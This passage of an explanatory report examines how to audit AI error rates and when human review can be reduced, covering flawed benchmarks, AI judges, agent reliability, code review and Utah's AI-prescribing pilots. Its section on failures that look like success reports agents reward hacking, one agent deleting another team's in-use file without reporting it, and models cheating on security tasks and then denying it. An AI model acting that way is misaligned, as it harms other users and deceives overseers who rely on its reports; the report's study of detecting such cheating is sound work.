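To save the auditor's time, a firm might compare the model's output with records that clerks typed in earlier. Suppose 0.5 percent of those records are wrong. A perfect model would then score about 99.5 percent, a 99.9 percent model about 99.4, and a 98 percent model about 97.5. The 99.9 percent model would appear to make about a quarter as many errors as the 98 percent model, when it actually makes a twentieth as many. In a sample of 2,995 documents, about 15 correct answers would be counted as errors because the records were wrong, so even a perfect model would fail the test.

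Public tests of AI models have the same problem. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined fifteen older tests, including several that researchers regarded as solved. They gave the questions to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. From a sample of 300 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and they corrected the answer to one more. (The paper's text says 5 percent of GSM8K is flawed, but these counts come to 9 percent.)

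On the original GSM8K sample, the models made an average of 10.1 apparent errors. On the cleaned version they made 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors came from flaws in the test. For SVAMP, another set of school problems, the share was 77 percent. The method misses any flawed question on which every model agrees with the wrong answer, so the cleaned tests probably still contain a few flawed questions.

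Cleaning the tests also made the models' real mistakes easier to see. OpenAI's o1, the best performer among the models of January 2025, made 3 errors on 1,236 cleaned mathematics questions. If the questions are a fair sample, that result supports a claim that the error rate is under 0.63 percent, but not that it is under 0.1 percent. The largest single cleaned test has 274 questions, so even a perfect score on it would support only a claim that the error rate is under 1.1 percent. Developers have since replaced those models, but *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) still finds uneven reliability on elementary prompts.

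Tests of AI agents can contain even more errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents scored higher without the faulty tasks, and their confidence was better calibrated, because a wrong answer key makes a confident right answer look like overconfidence.

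The document firm can fix most of this cheaply by rechecking every document on which the model and the records disagree. For the 15 false errors in the sample, this would cost about $30. Rechecking disagreements would not reveal cases where the model and the clerk made the same mistake, such as copying the order date instead of the invoice date.

### Choosing tasks after seeing the results

A firm might search its audit results for suppliers whose documents the model always gets right, and stop reviewing their documents. It can't use the same results to measure the model's accuracy on those suppliers. Suppose there are 100 suppliers, the auditor checks 100 documents from each, and the model gets 2 percent of every supplier's documents wrong. About 13 suppliers will show no errors by luck. The firm would record 100 percent accuracy for them, but the model will still get 2 percent of their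 next documents wrong.

Lijo simulated the same mistake with 200 tasks, each of which a model completed correctly 80 percent of the time. After ten attempts at each task, about 38 percent of the tasks had at least nine successes and were counted as reliable. Those tasks had an average success rate of 93 percent in the attempts used to pick them. When Lijo picked the tasks with half the attempts and measured them with the other half, the average was 80 percent, which matches the true rate.

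A firm that tries ten versions of its instructions and reports the best score makes the same error. It should test the best version on new documents.

### When the documents or the model change

An audit covers the documents, instructions and model version that the firm tested. If the developer replaces the model, the old sample provides little evidence about the new one, even if the new one is better on average, because an update can remove one kind of error and introduce another. Vendrow and colleagues found that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up the results of divisions that were already whole numbers, and did so 20 percent of the time when the right answer was prime. Three other models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time when asked which of two events happened second, while some models had no trouble with such questions.

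Changes in the model's surroundings can have a large effect too. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents' results on ordinary tasks and on matching tasks with hazards in the surroundings. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks passed 92.9 percent of them but only 46.3 percent of the hazardous ones. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth to first and Gemini 3.8 Flash falling from a tie for third to eighth. The researchers added the hazards on purpose, so an office should expect a smaller drop. But a firm that chose its model from the ordinary results might have chosen the wrong one.

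Continuing to audit costs much less than full review. Suppose the firm checks 236 random documents in each batch of 10,000 and restores full review if it finds two or more errors. If accuracy falls from 99.9 to 98 percent, the firm has a 95 percent chance of noticing in the first batch. If accuracy stays at 99.9 percent, it has a 2.4 percent chance of a false alarm. The checks cost $472 a batch, or 4.7 cents a document. They would usually miss a fall to 99.5 percent, but if each error costs $205, the firm wouldn't need to restore full review at that accuracy.

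### An AI judge as auditor

A second model could check far more documents than a person could, but people would still have to measure how often that judge is wrong. Suppose the judge flags a share s of wrong documents and a share u of right ones. The share of all documents it flags is F = sq + u(1 − q), so the error rate is

q = (F − u) / (s − u)

But the firm has to know u very precisely. The judge from the earlier examples flags 80 percent of wrong documents and 20 percent of right ones. With that judge, if the firm's estimate of u is off by 0.1 percentage points, its estimate of q is off by 0.17 points, which is more than the entire error rate of the 99.9 percent model.

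Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated when such a judge reduces the number of human checks needed for a given precision. They had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and eight on MMMU-Pro, a similar exam with images. Using the judge reduced the number of human checks needed in 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and audited model on MMLU-Pro, and in none of the 56 on MMMU-Pro.

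A judge can be right most of the time and still not reduce the number of human checks needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as a plain random sample. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and cut human checks by about 30 percent. Once Choi and colleagues added the judge's fees, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human check cost more than a minimum that ranged from 9 cents to $21.55 across the pairs. At $2 a check, four of the six would have saved money.

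A judge is less likely to save human checks when the model being audited is more accurate. By the same formula, auditing the 98 percent model with the judge described above would take about 23 times as many human checks as random sampling. A judge that caught 80 percent of errors would save checks only if it flagged fewer than 1.1 percent of the documents the model got right. For the 99.9 percent model, the limit is about 0.06 percent, so the judge would have to make fewer mistakes than the model it audits.

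Even these figures assume that the firm already has enough wrong documents to test the judge on. To find 100 of them in the 99.9 percent model's output, the firm would have to read about 100,000 documents. Choi and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and one way of correcting for the judge's errors. They cite other methods that rely less on a judge when it is less useful, and those should do better.

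They had better results using the model's own confidence scores. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5, they grouped answers by confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Grouping therefore gives the same precision with roughly a fifth fewer checks, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. Sampling the same number of answers from every group was worse than not grouping at all, with a typical error of 4.56 points.

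### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Two models with the same accuracy can require different methods for catching their errors. Suppose one 98 percent model always makes the same errors on the same 200 documents, while another has a 2 percent chance of failing on any document each time it runs. The firm could learn which documents the first model gets wrong and send those to a person. Running the second model twice and comparing the answers would find nearly all of its errors, but the same check would find none of the first model's.

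Rabanser and colleagues measure such differences in AI agents. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Result, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Faulty tools, changed formats, reworded instructions |
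| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How much harm its failures do | Share of tasks without a broken rule, severity when it breaks one |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Besides the 26 airline tasks, the agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail 20 percent of the time.

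Over those 24 months accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. A firm that rewrites its instructions after an audit should audit again. Calibration improved clearly in newer models, while discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA.

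The overall score rose slowly partly because of how it is built. Most models already scored near the maximum for coping with faulty tools and changed formats, so those two metrics had little room to improve. The score also gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, a choice Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. They ran each test with only one agent program. The score is also not an error rate, so a firm can't compare it with a review threshold.

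Results for other models are mixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies four of the metrics to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on a test where the best agents scored so high that accuracy was no longer informative. The September study of hazards, which included newer models, separated tasks that a model no longer solved in any of four attempts from tasks that it still solved in some. The first group was larger for all 13 models with four attempts, so inconsistency was the smaller part of the problem. Twelve of the 13 had a lower success rate with four tries at each hazardous task than with a single try at the ordinary version.

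### Errors that cost more than others

The audit counts every error equally, but the firm's loss depends on how much each error costs. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives a rough idea of the proportions. The site collects public reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated the harm in 3,607 of them as negligible in 41 percent of cases, minor in 38 percent, significant in 17 percent and severe in 3.4 percent. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misplaced file, so severe failures may be less common than these figures suggest.

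As a model improves, its owner has fewer errors from which to estimate what an error costs. Suppose that 3.4 percent of the document firm's errors are severe and cost $5,005 each, and the rest cost $36. The average is about $205, as in the running example. The 98 percent model makes 200 errors in 10,000 documents, of which about seven are severe, so the firm can estimate the average reasonably well. The 99.9 percent model makes only 10 errors, and there is a 71 percent chance that none of them is severe. In that case, the firm would estimate the cost of an error at $36 and set its review threshold at 6.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

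To show directly that fewer than one document in 10,000 contains a severe error, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 documents and find no severe errors. Checking them would cost $60,000.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 percent would have a good average. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

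### Failures that look like success

An auditor can also record a failure as a success. An agent may pass a task's checks without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Since December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reported how often agents do this, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

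In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

The scenarios are not a sample of office work, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent would cheat on invoices. They are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Still, the difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, and even the lowest rate is eight times the 0.1 percent total error rate of a 99.9 percent accurate system.

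Failures disguised as successes can greatly inflate a success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined the records of 22 models on a set of security tasks and found that they passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all runs and 3.4 percent of successful ones, so the amount of cheating found depends heavily on how closely the auditor looks.

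Reviewers have to check what an agent did, not just ask it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

The auditor therefore has to read the record of what the agent did as well as check the result, which takes longer. If reading one record takes 20 minutes, the 299 clean runs needed for "under 1 percent" cost $5,980 instead of $598. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both still miss a hack, and so builds shortcuts into the tasks and has software detect when an agent uses them. A firm could do something similar by leaving a file of finished answers where the agent can find it and logging whether the agent opens it. Like planted errors, this would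 measure only the kinds of cheating that somebody had thought of.

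## Human review in software, medicine and office work

According to the calculations so far, a firm should check less of its model's output as the error rate falls. There is little field evidence on whether firms do this. The most detailed evidence comes from software, where programmers reviewed one another's work long before they used AI.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that they merged into the product. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about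 90 percent of them as AI-written.

The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests as before, and software did most of the extra checking.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
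| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages make the fall in human review look larger than it was. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. People reviewed about 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310, more than twice as many. But the number nobody reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

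Review also took longer. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge. This is waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across the company fell only because more changes bypassed the reviewers.

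The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So quality did not drop suddenly, but with three times as many pull requests, a steady share still means about three times as many reverts.

Why quality held up is less clear. The AI may have written good code, or the automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as people used to. The human reviews may also have caught few faults, so losing some of them made little difference. The study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure the error rate before review or the share of faults that human and automated reviewers catch. Reverts also miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new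 projects, where developers chose when to start using AI.

The main limitation of this example for the argument about 98 and 99.9 percent is that nobody at the company appears to have measured an error rate and found it low enough to stop reviewing. People reviewed less because there was too much to read, as the model of busy reviewers described earlier predicts.

The company's spending also shows that the premise that review labour costs more than the model is less clear-cut for software than for invoices. Fees for Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is roughly $19 per pull request, the same as the cost of 19 minutes of a reviewer's time at $1 a minute.

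Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate was under 30 percent for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already about 50 percent before AI agents came into use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are.

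### Firms that plan to keep the reviewer

While human review was declining at that company, other firms were becoming more reluctant to do without it. VentureBeat surveyed businesses in July and August 2026 about AI agents that change live software or systems. Among businesses using such agents, the share that already allowed some changes with only automated checks, or were building systems to do so within a year, fell from 75 to 56 percent (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

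The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms that use autonomous agents. Each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples were not random. With a random sample of 118, the 56 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a 19-point fall would probably be too large to be chance. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped among those people, from 88 to 61 percent.

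The size of the July sample is less clear. A VentureBeat article of July 23, reposted by Machine Learning Times, covered a survey of 157 enterprises and put the share at two thirds. That survey may be the July one with firms that use no agents included. On the same basis, the August figure would be 47 percent. If it was an earlier survey, the share may have risen before it fell.

Plumb doesn't identify a cause, but another of its results suggests a possible one. Of the firms that test agents before release, 61 percent said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer. A firm that has seen this happen has good reason to think its true error rate is higher than its measured one. The 61 percent is not an error rate, because even a system that is 99.9 percent accurate will fail at least once a year if enough customers use it.

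The two sets of evidence don't necessarily conflict. The survey covers permissions and plans, and a firm can require human approval for every change even if its reviewers approve most changes without comment.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah loosens human review in three planned stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the pilot, the company Nolla Health has used AI to issue first prescriptions for acne since October 5, 2026. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and scan their faces with a phone.

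| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

The pilot moves from full review to an audit combined with selective review. By the rule of three, if the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is under about 3 percent. With no errors in 500 cases, the limit is about 0.6 percent.

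The pilot can move to its next stage with weaker results than these. The company needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If the AI disagreed with physicians in five of 100 cases, the company could claim only that its disagreement rate is below about 10 percent, and 25 disagreements in 500 cases would lower that limit to about 7 percent. Some disagreements will not be errors, because two good physicians may prefer different creams.

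The sample is also too small to rule out rare, serious harm. Even if none of the 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as one in 170. No regulator would accept that result as proof that a dangerous drug is safe, so the pilot's safety depends mainly on which drugs the AI is allowed to prescribe.

The AI in Utah's acne pilot may prescribe only topical treatments, which patients put on their skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's clinicians handle any other medication and any patients who don't improve. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, adds that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor. A patient given the wrong cream will usually have some irritation or a few weeks without improvement, and can stop using it. A physician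 can safely review cases up to a week later in the second stage because the first dose is unlikely to do lasting damage.

A rough calculation shows how much the short list matters. Suppose a physician's check costs $6 (two minutes at $3 a minute) and catches every error. If a wrong cream costs $50 in money and discomfort, and correcting the prescription costs $10, review is worth its cost only if the error rate is above 15 percent. Even the weaker results would then justify ending full review. If a wrong prescription cost $10,010 on average, the threshold would be 0.06 percent, and the company would need about 5,000 cases without an error to show that its error rate was lower.

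At an assumed $6, each physician check would also cost more than the $4.99 monthly subscription, so the company could hardly charge that price if a physician had to approve every prescription. If physicians check only the 10 percent sample, the average cost falls to 60 cents a prescription.

The list limits the harm from a wrong treatment more than the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless while the untreated disease gets worse. The weekly check-ins should catch some of these cases. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is enough to reveal uncommon mistakes if the test cases resembled real patients.

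Utah started an earlier pilot in January 2026, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which about 10 percent are randomly selected for a safety review. If all 250 were right, the error rate for that class would be under 1.2 percent. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of accuracy with insulin.

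Doctronic put its system's agreement with physicians at 99 percent, according to Deseret News (2026). At that rate, the system would disagree with physicians on 100 of every 10,000 renewals, and renewals involve drugs that can do more harm than an acne cream. But the patient already has a prescription from a licensed clinician, so the AI has fewer decisions to get wrong. Both pilots start with narrow tasks, so they provide little evidence about AI that could prescribe any drug to any patient.

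### When volume grows faster than errors shrink

A firm with a better model may use it for more work. If the document firm's volume tripled to 30,000 while its error rate halved from 2 to 1 percent, errors would rise from 200 to 300. Full review would take 1,000 hours instead of 333.

PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026) makes the same point about payments. At a 1 percent error rate, 100 problems a day implies 10,000 items a day. A 99.9 percent accurate system would still produce ten problems a day at that volume. The article is an opinion piece by an executive whose company sells payment software, and its figures are illustrative, not measured.

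The review threshold depends on the costs of a single document, so more volume doesn't by itself change it. A firm that can safely stop reviewing 10,000 documents can also stop reviewing 30,000 of the same kind. The audit doesn't have to grow either, because a sample of 299 documents with no errors supports the same claim about both batches. Volume matters most to a firm whose error rate is still above the threshold, because its review hours grow with every added document, even if its error rate has fallen.

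The total number of errors can also have consequences of its own. A regulator may overlook ten wrong payments but investigate a thousand. Each further error then costs more than the last, so the threshold falls as volume grows. A shortage of reviewers raises the threshold because it makes each check more expensive. The software company faced both pressures. Its error rate would have had to fall by two thirds just to keep the number of faulty changes from rising, while its reviewers had less time for each change.

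For invoices, the effect is probably small. Suppliers decide how many to send, and they won't send more just because the firm reads them accurately. The danger is greater where AI also makes the items that need review easier to produce. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the example of patent applications in Japan, which reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

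Naito's model compares the total time that review requires with the time that reviewers have. If the required time grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the required time must eventually exceed capacity. When the required time grows 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years, and cutting the work by 95 percent delays it by 11.4 years.

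Going from 98 to 99.9 percent accuracy would also cut a firm's review work by 95 percent if people had to read only the wrong items. If volume grew 30 percent a year, this improvement would keep the work manageable for another decade. If volume tripled every year, as it roughly did at the software company, the gain would last less than three years. Few firms could sustain such growth, and Naito has not calibrated the model to any real institution.

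Patent offices also provide some of the best evidence on what happens when reviewers run short of time. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners were reviewing ordinary applications, so the study doesn't measure how well people check AI. But it suggests that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when higher volume leaves them less time for each item, and a firm that counts only completed reviews will not notice.

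### When the law requires a person

The law may also require a firm to keep a reviewer, whatever the firm's error rate. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, so Nolla needed an exemption to drop physician approval, however accurate its system was. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that most practitioners regard medicine's division of labour as "kind of sacred", and that the law has to define it.

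In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. In Naito's summary, overseers must be able to monitor how the system works and to detect and deal with anomalies. High-risk uses include some decisions about hiring and credit, but probably not reading invoices. The article allows oversight to vary with the risk and doesn't require a person to check every output. It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, no matter how accurate the system is.

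The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the date these rules would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, so firms need to check which date now applies.

Liability can also lead people to review a model's work where no rule requires it. A lawyer or accountant who signs a document is responsible for it, and may want to read it even if the model that drafted it is nearly always right. That decision depends partly on the error rate, but also on how badly a single missed error could harm the professional's licence and reputation.

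### Whether a fixed duty is justified

One argument for a legal duty to review is that the firm may not bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose each wrong document costs the firm $205 and somebody else $4,800. With a 99.9 percent accurate model, the firm saves money by dropping review, because review pays for itself only when more than 1 percent of documents are wrong. If everyone's losses are counted, that threshold falls to 0.04 percent, and review is worth its cost if the reviewer catches at least 40 percent of the errors. A legal duty would then prevent the firm from saving money by imposing larger losses on others.

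Another argument is that the firm may not know its error rate well enough to be trusted with the decision, especially when the threshold is as low as 0.04 percent. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes on the renewal pilot, compares permission to prescribe with a medical licence. He and other experts want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but they don't necessarily oppose it.

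In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic renewal pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The board also objected to how late it had learned of the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. According to Hooper Lundy, a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions put the reported incidents between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring about the cases so far, but a few months of renewals could easily miss a rare and dangerous mistake.

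People affected by an error also need someone who can put it right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed the tools through which agents act, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop an action, 2 showed how to recover from a mistake, and 1 showed how anyone could challenge it. Developers may have such procedures without publishing them. Still, a firm that removes the reviewer may also remove the only person a customer could complain to, and an error rate doesn't measure that loss.

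The main argument against a fixed duty to review is that the required reviews may not help, because reviewers become less attentive as errors become rare and requests for approval pile up. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore save the checks for actions that are hard to undo or affect other people, and for cases where the system is uncertain. Naito cites a worry that the person in the loop becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system they don't really control. A fixed duty could then make things worse by letting the firm blame a reviewer who never had time to read the requests.

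A fixed duty to review also costs more per error caught as models improve. For the document firm, full review of the 99.9 percent model costs $20,000 and catches at most ten errors, which is at least $2,000 each. In medicine, review can also leave patients without care, because a physician can't spend the time it takes to approve a correct acne prescription on another patient. Boyd told KSL that Utah already has long waits, high prices and too few health workers. This objection to a fixed duty is strongest where patients would get no treatment without AI, and weaker where they would have a short wait for a good doctor.

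Utah's contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is meant to protect patients in another way. It bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. If patients could recover all their losses, those losses would become part of what an error costs the company, which would then have good reason to keep physicians wherever the errors they prevented would cost more than their pay.

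In practice, patients recover only part of their losses. In Zellinger and Thomson's malpractice example, only about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, and a patient prescribed a slightly worse cream is even less likely to sue. Liability therefore works best for harm that is serious and easy to trace. For smaller or hidden errors, the state must rely on the physicians' monthly sample and the company's reports. This is a reason to set the size of that sample by law, even where nobody has to approve each prescription.
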